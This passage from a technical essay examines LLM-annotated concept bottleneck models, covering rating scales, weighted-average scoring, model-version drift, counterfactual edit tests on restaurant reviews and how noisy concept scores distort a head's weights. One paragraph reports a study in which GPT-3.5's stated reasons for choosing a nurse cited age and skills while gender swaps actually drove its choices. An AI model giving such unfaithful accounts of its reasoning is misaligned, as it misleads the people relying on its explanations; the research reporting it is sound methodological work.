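An unusable reply can also be recorded as a "no". Debole and colleagues told their image annotator to answer only "yes" or "no" and reminded it if it didn't. If the second reply was still unusable, they recorded a 0, which is also the score for an absent concept.

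*Autorubric* (2026), which presents software for scoring texts against lists of criteria, recommends yes/no answers where a threshold is defensible and ordered levels where gradations are meaningful. For example, a yes/no answer suits whether a reviewer mentions a wait, and ordered levels suit food quality.

A scale with more levels doesn't necessarily give a finer measurement. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared numeric scales on six benchmarks. Overall, language models agreed with people most on a 0–5 scale and least on a 0–10 scale, although results varied a lot between benchmarks.

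One problem with long scales is heaping, where a model uses only a few of the available numbers. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had five open models score political texts from 1 to 9. Llama 3.3 70B gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. A likely cause is that some numbers are much more common than others in training data. In one large collection, "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent" or "26 percent". The head can't recover differences between texts that the annotator scored the same.

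Language models also tend to avoid the ends of a scale, particularly the top. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 36% of human judgements of learners' essays were a 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with at most about 4% for any of the three main language models. The true gap is probably smaller, because nearly half of the human averages lay exactly between two levels and the study rounded them up.

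Sunkavalli found something similar in the audit of twelve models as essay graders. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the models scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. But human scores contain errors, and some of the essays with the highest human scores were scored too high by chance, so any second rater would tend to give the top essays lower scores. Sunkavalli therefore repeated the analysis on four sets of English essays with two independent human ratings each. The models compressed the range of scores on two sets, showed no such tendency on the third, and widened the range on the fourth.

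If an annotator compresses the scale evenly, predictions remain as accurate, but interventions are distorted. Suppose that people would use the whole range from 1 to 9 for food, that the annotator uses only 3 to 7, and that each point on the people's scale is worth 0.25 stars. The head compensates by learning a weight of 0.5 stars per point. If a user sees a 7 for superb lamb and corrects it to 9, the prediction rises by a full star, even though 7 was already the annotator's highest score.

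### Reading out the answer

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a separate step picks one. Camuffo and colleagues give the formula:

*p*(*t*) = exp(*z*ₜ / *T*) / Σ exp(*z*ₛ / *T*)

Here *z*ₜ is the model's raw value for token *t*, the sum runs over all tokens *s*, and *T* is the temperature, which the user can usually set. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and at temperature 0 the system picks that token.

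The table shows invented probabilities at temperature 1 for the food score of two reviews, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Review | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely answer | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The lamb was decent for the price" | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 3 | 3.53 |
| "The lamb was all right, if a bit dry" | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 3 | 2.57 |

The weighted average is the sum of each answer multiplied by its probability. It differs by almost a point between the two reviews, while the most likely answer is the same for both. A single sampled answer for the first review would be 3 in 40% of runs and 4 in 35%. The average of five samples would typically fall within about 0.4 of the weighted average of 3.53, but it requires five times as many answers. If food has a weight of 0.5 stars per point, using the weighted average instead of the most likely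 answer raises the first review's predicted rating by 0.27 stars.

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the share of 3s for the first review from 40% to 51%. An average over samples therefore depends on the temperature, so training texts and new texts need the same setting.

*Judging It, Washing It* (2025) scored companies' climate disclosures from 1 to 5 and got better results from the weighted average than from a single sampled answer. Licht and colleagues found the same for most models and tasks, but the gain shrinks when a model puts nearly all its probability on one score. On survey responses about immigration, a small and a large Llama model both put the most probability on the score 6, but the large one put so much there that averaging hardly spread out its scores. If a model gave the first lamb review a 3 with probability 0.97 and a 4 with probability 0.03, the weighted average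 would be 3.03, almost the same as a hard score of 3. These probabilities are often badly calibrated, so a high one isn't evidence that the score is accurate.

Another obstacle is that OpenAI's service returned only the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, and for more than 90% of texts at least one of the nine possible scores was missing. The missing scores must be unlikely, so the average probably changes little, but the formula requires the probabilities of all nine.

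When a model reasons before it answers, its token probabilities may no longer reflect how unclear the text is. The Text Bottleneck Model, for example, has GPT-4 quote and weigh snippets first, and this reasoning may nearly settle the answer. Licht and colleagues left step-by-step reasoning out of their tests for this reason. A designer who wants both reasoning and a graded score has to run the whole prompt several times and average the answers.

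Like other soft scores, a weighted average leaves more room for leakage, because a reviewer's cheerful tone can raise it slightly without changing the most likely answer.

### One concept per call, or the whole list

When a language model scores a whole list of concepts in one reply, each new score depends on the ones already written. A low food score can lower the service score that follows. In separate calls, the service score can't depend on the food score, although the reviewer's general mood can still affect both. This would explain why separate calls roughly halved the halo effect in Sunkavalli's audit.

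*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared the two formats on a larger scale, using 5,003 text-criterion pairs from nine collections. Three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) judged each text first one criterion at a time and then on all its criteria in one call.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that differ between the two formats | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
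| Judgements that differ when the same joint call runs twice | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Saving from joint calls | 45% | 44% | 19% |

The second row comes from about a tenth of the texts. On those texts, switching formats changed more judgements than a rerun did, by 9.5, 3.5 and 10.3 percentage points. So the format has an effect beyond random variation. But the joint runs came eight days after the separate ones, so changes on the providers' side may explain part of the difference.

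Joint calls hardly changed average accuracy. Of the 27 combinations of model and collection, 23 showed no clear change. Luna and Gemini each gained about 6 points on learners' essays and lost about 5 points on one other collection. Only the two gains remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

These results don't measure inter-concept leakage directly, because the study did not report how strongly the scores on different criteria correlated in each format. Equal accuracy doesn't rule out leakage, because when a review is unclear about the service, an annotator that copies the food score can be right as often as one that guesses, and more often if good food and good service usually go together.

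Something like this may have happened with the learners' essays. In joint calls, Luna's accuracy rose from 13% to 31% on syntax, from 12% to 26% on vocabulary and from 8% to 19% on phraseology, but fell from 45% to 33% on cohesion. This is consistent with scores moving towards a common level for each essay, though other explanations are possible. Comparing the correlations between concepts in the two formats could test this.

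Joint calls cut the number of requests from 5,003 to 1,021 but saved proportionally less money, because each model still had to reason about every criterion and explain its answer. Separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much as joint calls for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. The ratio would be higher for a bottleneck with 30 concepts, because these texts had only about five criteria each.

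Each call in the Text Bottleneck Model scores several reviews on one concept. This avoids dependence between concepts but creates dependence between reviews, because the second review's score is generated after the first's. Such dependence can be strong, as when Claude Sonnet 5 gave identical labels to whole batches of 50 fake-news sentences.

### The order of concepts and options

Because each score in a joint list depends on what comes before it, the order of the list matters in principle. If food comes before service, for example, the food score may influence the service score. A designer can measure this effect without human labels by scoring a few hundred reviews with the list in two different orders and comparing the changes with those from rerunning the same order.

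The order of the answer options can also affect the score. Camuffo and colleagues compare this to order effects in surveys, where people's answers depend on which option they see first. For an ambiguous review, a model might give "positive" a probability of 0.6 when that option comes first and 0.4 when it comes last. With a fixed order, every such review would get the same hard score, and the error would look like a consistent judgement. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* shuffled the options for the language models, which turns a constant bias into random errors. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities would give 0.5 in this example and remove the bias, but it would take twice as many model calls.

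### Repeated runs

Most of the variation between identical calls comes from sampling. Sunkavalli had each model score every essay at least three times at temperature 0.7. Temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the model. At temperature 0, one model gave identical scores every time, but the others still varied a little, presumably because of how the hosting service runs them.

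The audit measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between essays. With *k* runs averaged, this is

φ(*k*) = essay variance / (essay variance + run variance / *k*)

The average variance was 13,716 between essays on the same topic and 1,877 between runs, which gives a reliability of 0.88 for one run and 0.96 for the average of three. Nine of the twelve models reached 0.80 with one run, and the other three needed two.

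Neither number measures accuracy. If a grader scores every essay 150 points too low on average across runs, with a random error of about 43 points (the square root of 1,877), the typical total error is √(150² + 43²) = 156 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the random error to 14 points and the total to 151. The constant error is the same in every run, so comparing runs can't reveal it. The best model's error against human scores was smaller than the difference between two trained raters on only one of the four sets of English essays.

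*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) reports an even sharper contrast between consistency and accuracy. GPT-4.1 read comments from about 10,000 baseball fans about their day at the stadium and predicted the rating from 0 to 10 that each had given. Three runs gave identical predictions for 87% of fans and came within one point of each other for 99.9%. But only 36% of the predictions matched the fan's rating, and on average they were about one point too low. Hong and colleagues argue that this is partly because a fan's overall verdict can really differ from the incidents the fan chose to write about, such as long queues on an otherwise perfect day. Agreement between runs can't test this explanation, because the model could repeat the same mistakes in every run.

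### A new model behind the same head

Replacing the annotator model changes the scores much more than rerunning it. In Sunkavalli's audit, twelve models scored the same Brazilian essays, and their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6). All twelve still correlated about equally well with the human scores, at 0.47 to 0.56, because correlation ignores constant differences. On the English essays, the gap between the most lenient and the most severe of eleven models was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Eleven graders tend to spread more widely than two, but the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters on a measure that adjusts for the number of graders.

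Moving to a newer model from the same company didn't keep the scores stable either.

| Change of model | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would produce, and they had no common direction. Agreement with people also changed in four of the five cases. Sunkavalli had expected only the average to change, which anyone tracking only agreement would have missed. The models all ran on one hosting platform, so the shifts may come partly from the platform.

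In a concept bottleneck, a new version of the annotator has the same effect as an edited concept record. The scores change, but the frozen head keeps the weights it learned from the old scores. If the new version shifts the score of concept *j* by δⱼ, a linear head's prediction shifts by Σⱼ *w*ⱼδⱼ, where *w*ⱼ is the weight of concept *j*.

Suppose that food is scored from 0 to 10 with a weight of 0.3 stars per point, and that a new model version scores it 1.33 points lower, the same share of the scale as the drop with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every predicted rating then falls by about 0.4 stars. If a review site flags restaurants with a predicted rating below 3, a restaurant that had 3.2 last month is now flagged. The explanation looks reasonable because the food score is lower, and a reader would conclude that the cooking has got worse. The ranking of restaurants by food score hasn't changed,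 so checking the correlation with human scores would not detect the shift.

A more sensitive check is to score a fixed set of texts again at regular intervals. In the audit, comparing the average scores of 20 essays under the old and new versions would have detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays. In a concept bottleneck model, each concept needs its own comparison, because a new version could score service more harshly and food more generously, and the two shifts could cancel out in the average prediction.

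A model's judgements can change while its name stays the same. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* sent the same requests to DeepSeek twice, eight days apart and under the same model name, and got the same judgement in only 80% of cases. On the second day, two more runs with different settings for how much the model reasons before answering each matched that day's rerun in 86% to 87% of cases, so the judgements changed more over the eight days than between settings. The study reached DeepSeek through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various hosts, and the mix of hosts had changed between the two dates. Gemini gave the same judgement in 97% of cases after eight days.

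None of this affects a bottleneck that uses a smaller scoring model trained on the language model's labels once training is over, because its owner holds the scoring model. A bottleneck that calls a hosted language model for every new text can also lose access to that model. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider ended access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had scored the Brazilian essays but before it had scored the English ones. If the same happened to a deployed bottleneck, its owner would have to find another model, rescore the training texts and refit the head.

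## Do scores follow the concept when the text is edited?

A concept score can stay the same when the wording, format and model version change and still measure the wrong thing. Comparing it with human scores reveals this only if the concepts vary separately across the reviews, and they usually don't. Restaurants with good food tend to have good service too, so a model that scores service partly by the food will agree with people nearly all the time.

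In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) describes two service scores that both sort every review correctly, although one is slightly higher whenever the food is good. Rewriting only the sentence about the food changes that score but not the other.

Natural reviews that praise the food and complain about the waiter would also show the difference, but they are rare and may be unusual in other ways. An edit makes an ordinary review conflicting without changing anything else, so a change in the service score must come from the edit or from random variation between runs.

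### Restaurant reviews that people rewrote

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of such edits, made to compare methods of explaining a model's predictions. The collection started with 2,299 OpenTable reviews of 1,084 restaurants. Crowd workers were given a goal, such as making the opinion of the food negative, and rewrote a review as if only that aspect of the meal had been different. Some goals were to hide what the reviewer thought of an aspect. The collection has 15,089 texts, including the originals.

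The paper illustrates this with a toy review, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Making the opinion of the food negative gives "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter." Removing the mention of food gives "Excellent decor, but rude waiter."

Five workers then labelled each text's food, service, noise and ambiance as positive, negative or impossible to tell, and five workers rated the whole text from one to five stars. The majority label matched the goal of the edit in 99% of cases. Abraham and colleagues used these labels to form edit pairs, each made up of two versions of one review whose labels differ on a single aspect. In 898 pairs, the food is negative in one version and positive in the other, and 1,145 pairs differ in the same way on noise.

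The star ratings show how much each aspect matters to readers. Editing a review's description of the food from negative to positive raised the rating by 1.84 stars on average, compared with 0.98 for service, 0.93 for ambiance and 0.72 for noise. These figures are somewhat imprecise because people don't always write the same edit. In 176 cases, two edits of the same review had the same goal, and most of these pairs received ratings within one star of each other.

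### Edit one concept, score them all

To test a concept bottleneck, a researcher edits one concept in a review and has the annotator score the original and the edited version on every concept in the list. Repeating this for each concept over many reviews fills a table with a row for each concept edited and a column for each concept scored. Each cell is

*M*ⱼₖ = average of [*s*ₖ(edited review) − *s*ₖ(original review)] / Δⱼ

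Here *j* is the edited concept, *k* is the scored concept, *s*ₖ is the score for *k*, and Δⱼ is the intended change in *j*. If an edit changes the food from good (+1) to bad (−1), Δⱼ is −2. Dividing by Δⱼ prevents edits in opposite directions from cancelling out.

When *j* and *k* are the same concept, the cell is the on-target response, which should be 1. When they differ, the cell is the off-target drift, which should be 0 if people see no change in concept *k*. If people do see a change, the researcher should subtract the change in the human label from the change in the score before dividing.

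The invented restaurant review from earlier can serve as an example, with three edits:

- Food: "The lamb was dry and the bread was stale."
- Service: "Our waiter brought the wine at once and could not have been kinder."
- Noise: "You can talk without raising your voice."

Suppose the annotator gives graded scores between −1 and +1, such as the average of the possible answers weighted by their probabilities. Each cell below shows the score after the edit, followed by *M* for this one review.

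| Edit | Food score | Service score | Noise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.9 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Food becomes bad (Δ = −2) | −0.9 / **0.90** | −0.9 / 0.20 | −0.8 / 0.10 |
| Service becomes good (Δ = +2) | +1.0 / 0.05 | +0.9 / **0.70** | −0.4 / 0.10 |
| Noise becomes pleasant (Δ = +2) | +0.9 / 0 | −0.4 / 0.05 | +0.9 / **0.75** |

The on-target responses, in bold, are all fairly high. But spoiling the lamb also lowered the service score from −0.5 to −0.9, although the waiter's behavior did not change. The superb lamb had apparently made the original service score too high, given the forgotten wine. This also explains why the on-target response for service is only 0.70.

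The pattern of drift can help identify its cause. If drift comes from a halo effect, food edits should cause the most, because food affects the overall rating most. If it comes from two concepts having overlapping definitions, it should appear mainly between those two. For example, an annotator that counts noise as part of ambiance will change the ambiance score after a noise edit but not the food score.

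Hard scores would show none of the drift in this table, because the most likely answer for service is −1 both before and after the food edit, and −1 is the lowest score. Hard scores show drift only in reviews where the annotator was close to choosing another answer, so a test with hard scores needs more reviews, including some where the service is neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

Averages can also hide drift if the food edit raises the service score in some reviews and lowers it in others. A second table with the average absolute change shows this drift.

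Testing a long list of concepts requires many scores. With four concepts and 100 reviews, the annotator has to score four concepts in each of five versions of every review (the original and one edit per concept), which makes 2,000 scores. With 30 concepts, the number is 93,000. Editing only the five concepts with the largest weights in the head, and still scoring all 30, would take 18,000.

### Placebo edits and verdict-only edits

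Scores also change for reasons unrelated to the concepts, because annotators vary between runs and react to wording. A placebo edit measures this by replacing neutral words with synonyms, such as "our waiter" with "our server", which should leave every score unchanged. If a placebo edit changes 6% of the service scores and a food edit changes 8%, the food edit is almost no evidence that service scores depend on food.

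A placebo edit should be about as large as the edits it is compared with. Klein used synonym swaps as placebos and acknowledged that they are smaller than CEBaB's human rewrites. In the restaurant review, changing the superb lamb and bread to superb duck and potatoes would be closer in size to the food edit without changing how good the food was.

A verdict-only edit changes only the reviewer's overall judgement. In the restaurant review, "We will be back all the same" becomes "We will never return." The lamb is still superb, so the food score should stay at +1. The reviewer would presumably give fewer stars, and if the food score falls too, it contains task leakage. The formula for *M* also applies here, with Δ = −2 for a verdict that turns from favourable to unfavourable. The edit would also show that the +1 for ambiance was wrong, because that score would drop when the plan to return disappeared.

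These edits can distinguish the three annotators of food quality described earlier, each of which looked acceptable on at least one ordinary test. Suppose every food edit leaves the overall verdict unchanged, every verdict edit reverses it, and each annotator makes errors at the same rates on edited reviews as on natural ones.

| | Careless | Sentiment | Near-perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on natural reviews | 80% | 80% | 97% |
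| Response of the food score to food edits | 0.60 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Drift of the food score after verdict edits | 0 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Food scores that a placebo changes | 32% | 0% | 0% |

The near-perfect annotator errs only when food and rating conflict. Most reviews have this conflict after an edit, so editing the verdict changes 15% of the annotator's food scores.

In practice, food edits also change the overall impression, by 1.84 stars in CEBaB. If a review has no separate verdict, an annotator that only detects the reviewer's mood will respond strongly to a food edit and look excellent. A high on-target response is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness without the other rows of the table.

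Edits that change only a review's overall verdict work best on reviews that describe the concept in detail, because people also infer concepts from the verdict alone. CEBaB includes the pair "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Neither mentions the room, but three of the five workers labelled the ambiance negative in the first, and three couldn't tell in the second. If a language model's ambiance score changed between these two reviews, the change would match how some careful readers judged them.

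### Detectors that react to the wrong attribute

Klein applied this kind of test to detectors that detect a concept from a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Each detector is a linear formula that turns those numbers into one score. Using Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, Klein trained many detectors for each of four pairs of attributes. In each pair, one attribute was the target and the other, which Klein calls a nuisance, was something the detector should ignore.

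In the main experiment, the nuisance matched the target in 90% of the training texts. For example, 90% of the training reviews with good service also had good food. The match is weaker in CEBaB itself, at about 80% for good service and 73% for bad. For surgeons and nurses, 90% is close to the rates in the biographies, where 85% of the surgeons were men and 91% of the nurses were women.

Klein used CEBaB's human edits for the restaurant reviews and had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, write the rest. Two language models judged most of the edits. They saw the original and the edit in random order, without being told which was which or what the edit was meant to change. An edit counted only if both judges found that the target had stayed the same and the nuisance had changed, with no other major change and no loss of fluency. For the product reviews, Klein checked the nuisance with a word list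 instead, and the judges also had to find the strength of the opinion unchanged.

The table gives the range of shifts for detectors whose accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was within 0.01 of the best. A shift of 1 means that editing the nuisance moved the score by an amount equal to the average score gap between the two target classes.

| Target | Nuisance | Accepted edits | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
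|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad service | Good or bad food | 86 of 210 | 0.46 to 0.89 | 0.26 to 0.72 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,451 of 1,561 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| Negative product review | First person ("I", "my") | 736 of 1,083 | 0.11 to 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.31 |
| Negative product review | Negation ("not", "never") | 834 of 1,427 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.12 |

All of the best service detectors, 37 for Qwen and 39 for Gemma, reacted to edits of what a review said about the food. For the worst of them, these edits moved the service score almost as far as a real change in service would. Placebo edits typically moved scores by only 0.01 to 0.06. All of these detectors also responded properly when the service itself changed, with shifts of 0.84 to 1.19, so they would all have passed a test of the on-target response alone.

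Among reasonably accurate detectors, accuracy did not reliably predict how strongly a detector reacted to the nuisance. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, so more accurate detectors reacted less in some settings and more in others.

The training sample caused most of the reaction. When Klein balanced it so that food and service were unrelated, the shifts for service fell to between 0.02 and 0.28 for Qwen and between −0.10 and 0.08 for Gemma. The first-person results also support this. In naturally occurring product reviews, "I" and "my" are about equally common whether the review is positive or negative, while negation is twice as common in negative reviews. But detectors trained on samples with the same artificial correlation reacted more to the first person than to negation.

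After balancing, food edits still shifted Qwen's service scores for individual reviews, raising some and lowering others. The typical average shift was 0.07, but the typical absolute shift was 0.25, compared with 0.06 for placebos.

These numbers don't carry over to a language model that scores concepts from a prompt. GPT-4 isn't fitted to a sample of reviews in which food and service go together, so it has no equivalent of the 90%, although it was presumably trained on many ordinary reviews in which they do. The test itself does carry over, since it needs only texts and scores, and so does the finding that equally accurate scores can change in very different ways after the same edit. The results apply more directly to bottlenecks that train a smaller scorer. The concept layer in CT-CBM, for instance, is much like one of Klein's detectors, and its training reviews contain whatever correlations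 reviewers produce.

### Edits and prompted scores

There is less evidence on prompted scores, and none of it comes from a concept bottleneck. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) designed 18 kinds of edit, each targeting a particular quality of a generated text, and had people check the effects. They found that language models confuse criteria they are supposed to judge separately. This is off-target drift in prompted scores, though the models tested are now more than two years old.

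Prompted models can also fail to react to edits that should change their scores. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested whether seven language models notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits widened the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more confident, for example by deleting "may". Control edits changed only the formatting, register or clause order. Each model graded the claims on a scale, and the researchers turned the grades into verdicts using a cutoff chosen to keep the verdict unchanged for at least 90% of the control edits.

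On average, the models kept their verdict after 94.5% of the control edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate of correct changes, at 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 9.3%. Models changed their verdict more often when an edit widened a claim than when it made the claim more confident (38.3% against 26.2%), and least often when it deleted a hedge such as "may".

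A food score would probably respond better than this. Overconfidence is subtle to judge, many of the edits changed only a few words, and an edit that moved a grade without crossing the cutoff counted as unnoticed. Most of the seven models were also small and cheap. But the study shows that low drift alone doesn't make a model good, since a model that hardly reacts to anything also has low drift. The drift in each column of a concept bottleneck's table should therefore be reported with that column's on-target response.

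The reasons a language model gives for its scores can't replace testing it with edited text. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was more qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

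### When an edit changes too much

The test assumes that an edit changes only one concept, which is often untrue. In CEBaB, the share of characters that workers changed clusters around 28% and 77%. One original reads "At the heart of it, this is a HOTEL restaurant." The worker asked to make the noise negative replaced it with "At the heart of it, this is an extremely loud restaurant." This also removed the mention of the hotel, and the typical rating fell from three stars to one. Klein's two judges found some other major change in 22% and 32% of the food edits they examined.

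Many real pairs of concepts can't vary independently, although Matton, Ness and colleagues assume that the concepts in a question can. Klein tried swapping the group named in comments about Muslims or gay people to see whether toxicity detectors reacted to the group. In a sentence about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple, replacing the couple changes the accusation as well as the group. The judges accepted only 13% of one set of swaps and 29% of another, and Klein left these swaps out of the main results.

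Even an edit that looks empty can change the meaning. Chen and colleagues had a language model pad sentences with filler to make control edits that were meant to be harmless, but it added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something the evidence doesn't support. For 67% of the padded sentences in the first batch, most human readers thought the claim had changed. Rewriting the prompt three times didn't stop this, but automatically checking for a fixed list of forbidden phrases cut the share to 11%.

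An edited text can also be strange. If the restaurant review is edited to make the lamb dry, it complains about everything but still ends with "We will be back all the same", and a score may change because the text no longer makes sense. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal editor that would change the named attribute, preserve all the content relevant to the label, and produce only texts that could have occurred in the training data. One of the paper's methods also requires the versions of a text to be equally natural apart from the attribute. This requirement isn't met when one version needs a one-word change and another needs a longer, clumsier rewrite. In the restaurant review, changing "superb" to "dreadful" takes one word, but turning the waiter's neglect into good service means replacing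 the whole sentence.

Several pipelines restrict the editor to limit these problems. Klein's editor for product reviews only proposed replacements for particular phrases, such as "fails" for "doesn't work". Software then made the replacements by exact match, so nothing else in the review could change, and rejected edits that altered more than 35% of the words. Matton, Ness and colleagues both replace and remove values, and they sample the tested model's answers several times per edit. A few samples per question give noisy estimates, so they fit a statistical model that assumes related concepts have effects of similar size and uses data from all the questions to estimate the effects in each one.

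Editing models also make mistakes. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, found that their editing model often confused which answer option referred to which of two people. They fixed this by calling the people "Person 1" and "Person 2" throughout. A review that compares two restaurants could cause the same confusion. If the editing model made the wrong restaurant's food sound bad, a good annotator would look unresponsive.

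The weakness that is hardest to detect arises when one language model, or several from the same family, writes, checks and scores the edits. Suppose GPT-4 classifies "The lamb was fine" as a complaint. It might write that sentence to make the food negative, approve the edit, and then score the food at −1. The on-target response would be perfect, even though many readers would call the food acceptable. Chen and colleagues therefore used separate model families for writing, checking and judging, and had three people decide whether each edit had changed the claim. The three readers confirmed the intended direction for 246 of the 288 edits that were meant to change it.

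Klein's pipeline is less strict because gpt-oss-120b wrote the edits of product reviews and was also one of the two judges. It accepted 90% of its own negation edits, while the other judge, a Qwen model, accepted 61%. When Klein planted errors that made an opinion clearly stronger or weaker, gpt-oss-120b alone accepted 58% to 68% of them, and the two judges together accepted at most 18%.

On CEBaB, Klein could compare the judges with human labels. Together, the two judges rejected 84% of the edits that had failed according to the crowd workers, and 94% of the edits they accepted were correct. They also rejected half of the correct edits, which matters if the accepted edits are easier than the rest. Filtering did change the results for service, where the best Qwen detectors shifted by 0.61 to 1.15 over all 210 human edits and by 0.46 to 0.89 over the accepted ones.

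Human checkers don't fully solve the problem either, because people can disagree about what an edit changed. One of Chen and colleagues' three readers consistently thought that naming a thing more precisely changed what a sentence claimed, and the other two almost never did. The written instructions didn't cover the question, so the researchers dropped those edits. The same kind of question comes up in a concept bottleneck when an edit moves the restaurant's tables further apart and the annotator reasonably raises the scores for both ambiance and noise.

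## What do wrong scores do to the model built on them?

The prediction head receives only the concept scores, not the text. It learns the weights that best predict the label from those scores, so a faulty score distorts the weights as well as the predictions. The predictions may be almost as accurate, because the head can use the score of a related concept instead. But the weights serve as the model's explanation, so people who read them will be misled about which concepts matter for the label.

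### Noise in one score, credit for another

Suppose food and service each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across restaurant reviews, and they correlate at 0.6. Each point of food adds one star to the rating, and service adds nothing. Other factors, unrelated to either, add as much variance to the rating as food does. With correct scores, a linear head would learn a weight of 1 for food and 0 for service.

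Now suppose the annotator scores service correctly but adds random errors to the food score, also with a variance of 1. If food were the only concept, its weight would fall to 0.5. Jerzak and Jessee (2025), in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, give the standard formula, in which the true weight is multiplied by

λ = σ²(*X*) / (σ²(*X*) + σ²(*U*))

where *X* is the true concept and *U* the error. A high food score now reflects good food in part and a lucky error in part, so the head discounts it. Statisticians call this attenuation bias.

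With service on the list, the formula uses only the variation in food that service can't predict, which is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The errors are as large as before, so food's weight falls further, to 0.64 / (0.64 + 1) = 0.39. Service makes up for part of the missing 0.61. Each point of service goes with 0.6 points of food on average, so service gets a weight of 0.61 × 0.6 = 0.37. From these weights, a reader would conclude that diners care about service nearly as much as food.

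People often rescale every input to a variance of 1 before they compare weights, and Jerzak and Jessee show that this makes the shrinkage a little milder. Food's weight in the example would be 0.55, with service still at 0.37. If the service score is as noisy as the food score, the weights are 0.45 for food and 0.16 for service. So a concept can look important partly because it is easy to score.

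The damage is hardest to notice when the concepts are closely related. If food and service correlate at 0.9 and only the food score is noisy, the weights become 0.16 for food and 0.76 for service. The head still explains 84% of what correct food scores would explain, compared with 61% when the correlation is 0.6, so the higher correlation improves the predictions even though it makes the explanation much worse.

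More data doesn't correct the false weight of 0.37. With 250 training texts, its standard error is about 0.08, so it already looks well established, and a larger sample would only shrink that error. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated tests of the common claim that one measure predicts an outcome over and above a related one. False positives were most frequent, in some cases approaching 100%, when samples were large and measures were moderately reliable.

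The word "moderately" is in dispute. When both scores in the example get noisier together, the false weight on service rises to 0.17 and then falls, because eventually neither score contains much information. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* derives the relationship without assuming that the measures are equally reliable, and calls such a rise and fall an artefact. The example fits that view, because if service is always scored correctly, its weight only rises as food gets noisier, towards the 0.6 it would have if food were missing from the list. Leaving out an important concept misleads readers in the same way, a problem that Feng and colleagues also raise.

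The formula assumes that errors are unrelated to the true value, but errors in yes/no scores depend on it, because the only possible error on a true "yes" is a "no". *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) makes this point about categories in general and concludes that the classical result need not apply. If a concept is present in half the reviews and an annotator is wrong at random 10% of the time, a head trained on that concept alone learns 0.8 of the true weight, while the formula predicts 0.71.

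How much wrong scores matter in practice varies. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) used language-model judgements to find which features of an interview answer predict its quality. The study then added noise to those judgements based on their measured reliability and extrapolated back to estimate the results with noiseless judgements. After this correction, which accounts only for random errors, relevance to the research question remained by far the strongest predictor, but some weaker predictors lost statistical significance.

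### Errors that follow the label

A systematic error need not affect the weights. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) shows this with a simulation in which the slope stays at 0.49. Errors related to the label, however, can affect the weights. Camuffo and colleagues warn that errors tied to a study's variables can push a coefficient in any direction and even reverse its sign.

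A different annotator in the food example might make no random errors but allow the reviewer's general mood to affect the food score. It would add half a point for every star that came from something other than food.

| Food scores | Weight of food | Weight of service | Variation in ratings explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 0 | 50% |
| Random errors | 0.39 | 0.37 | 30% |
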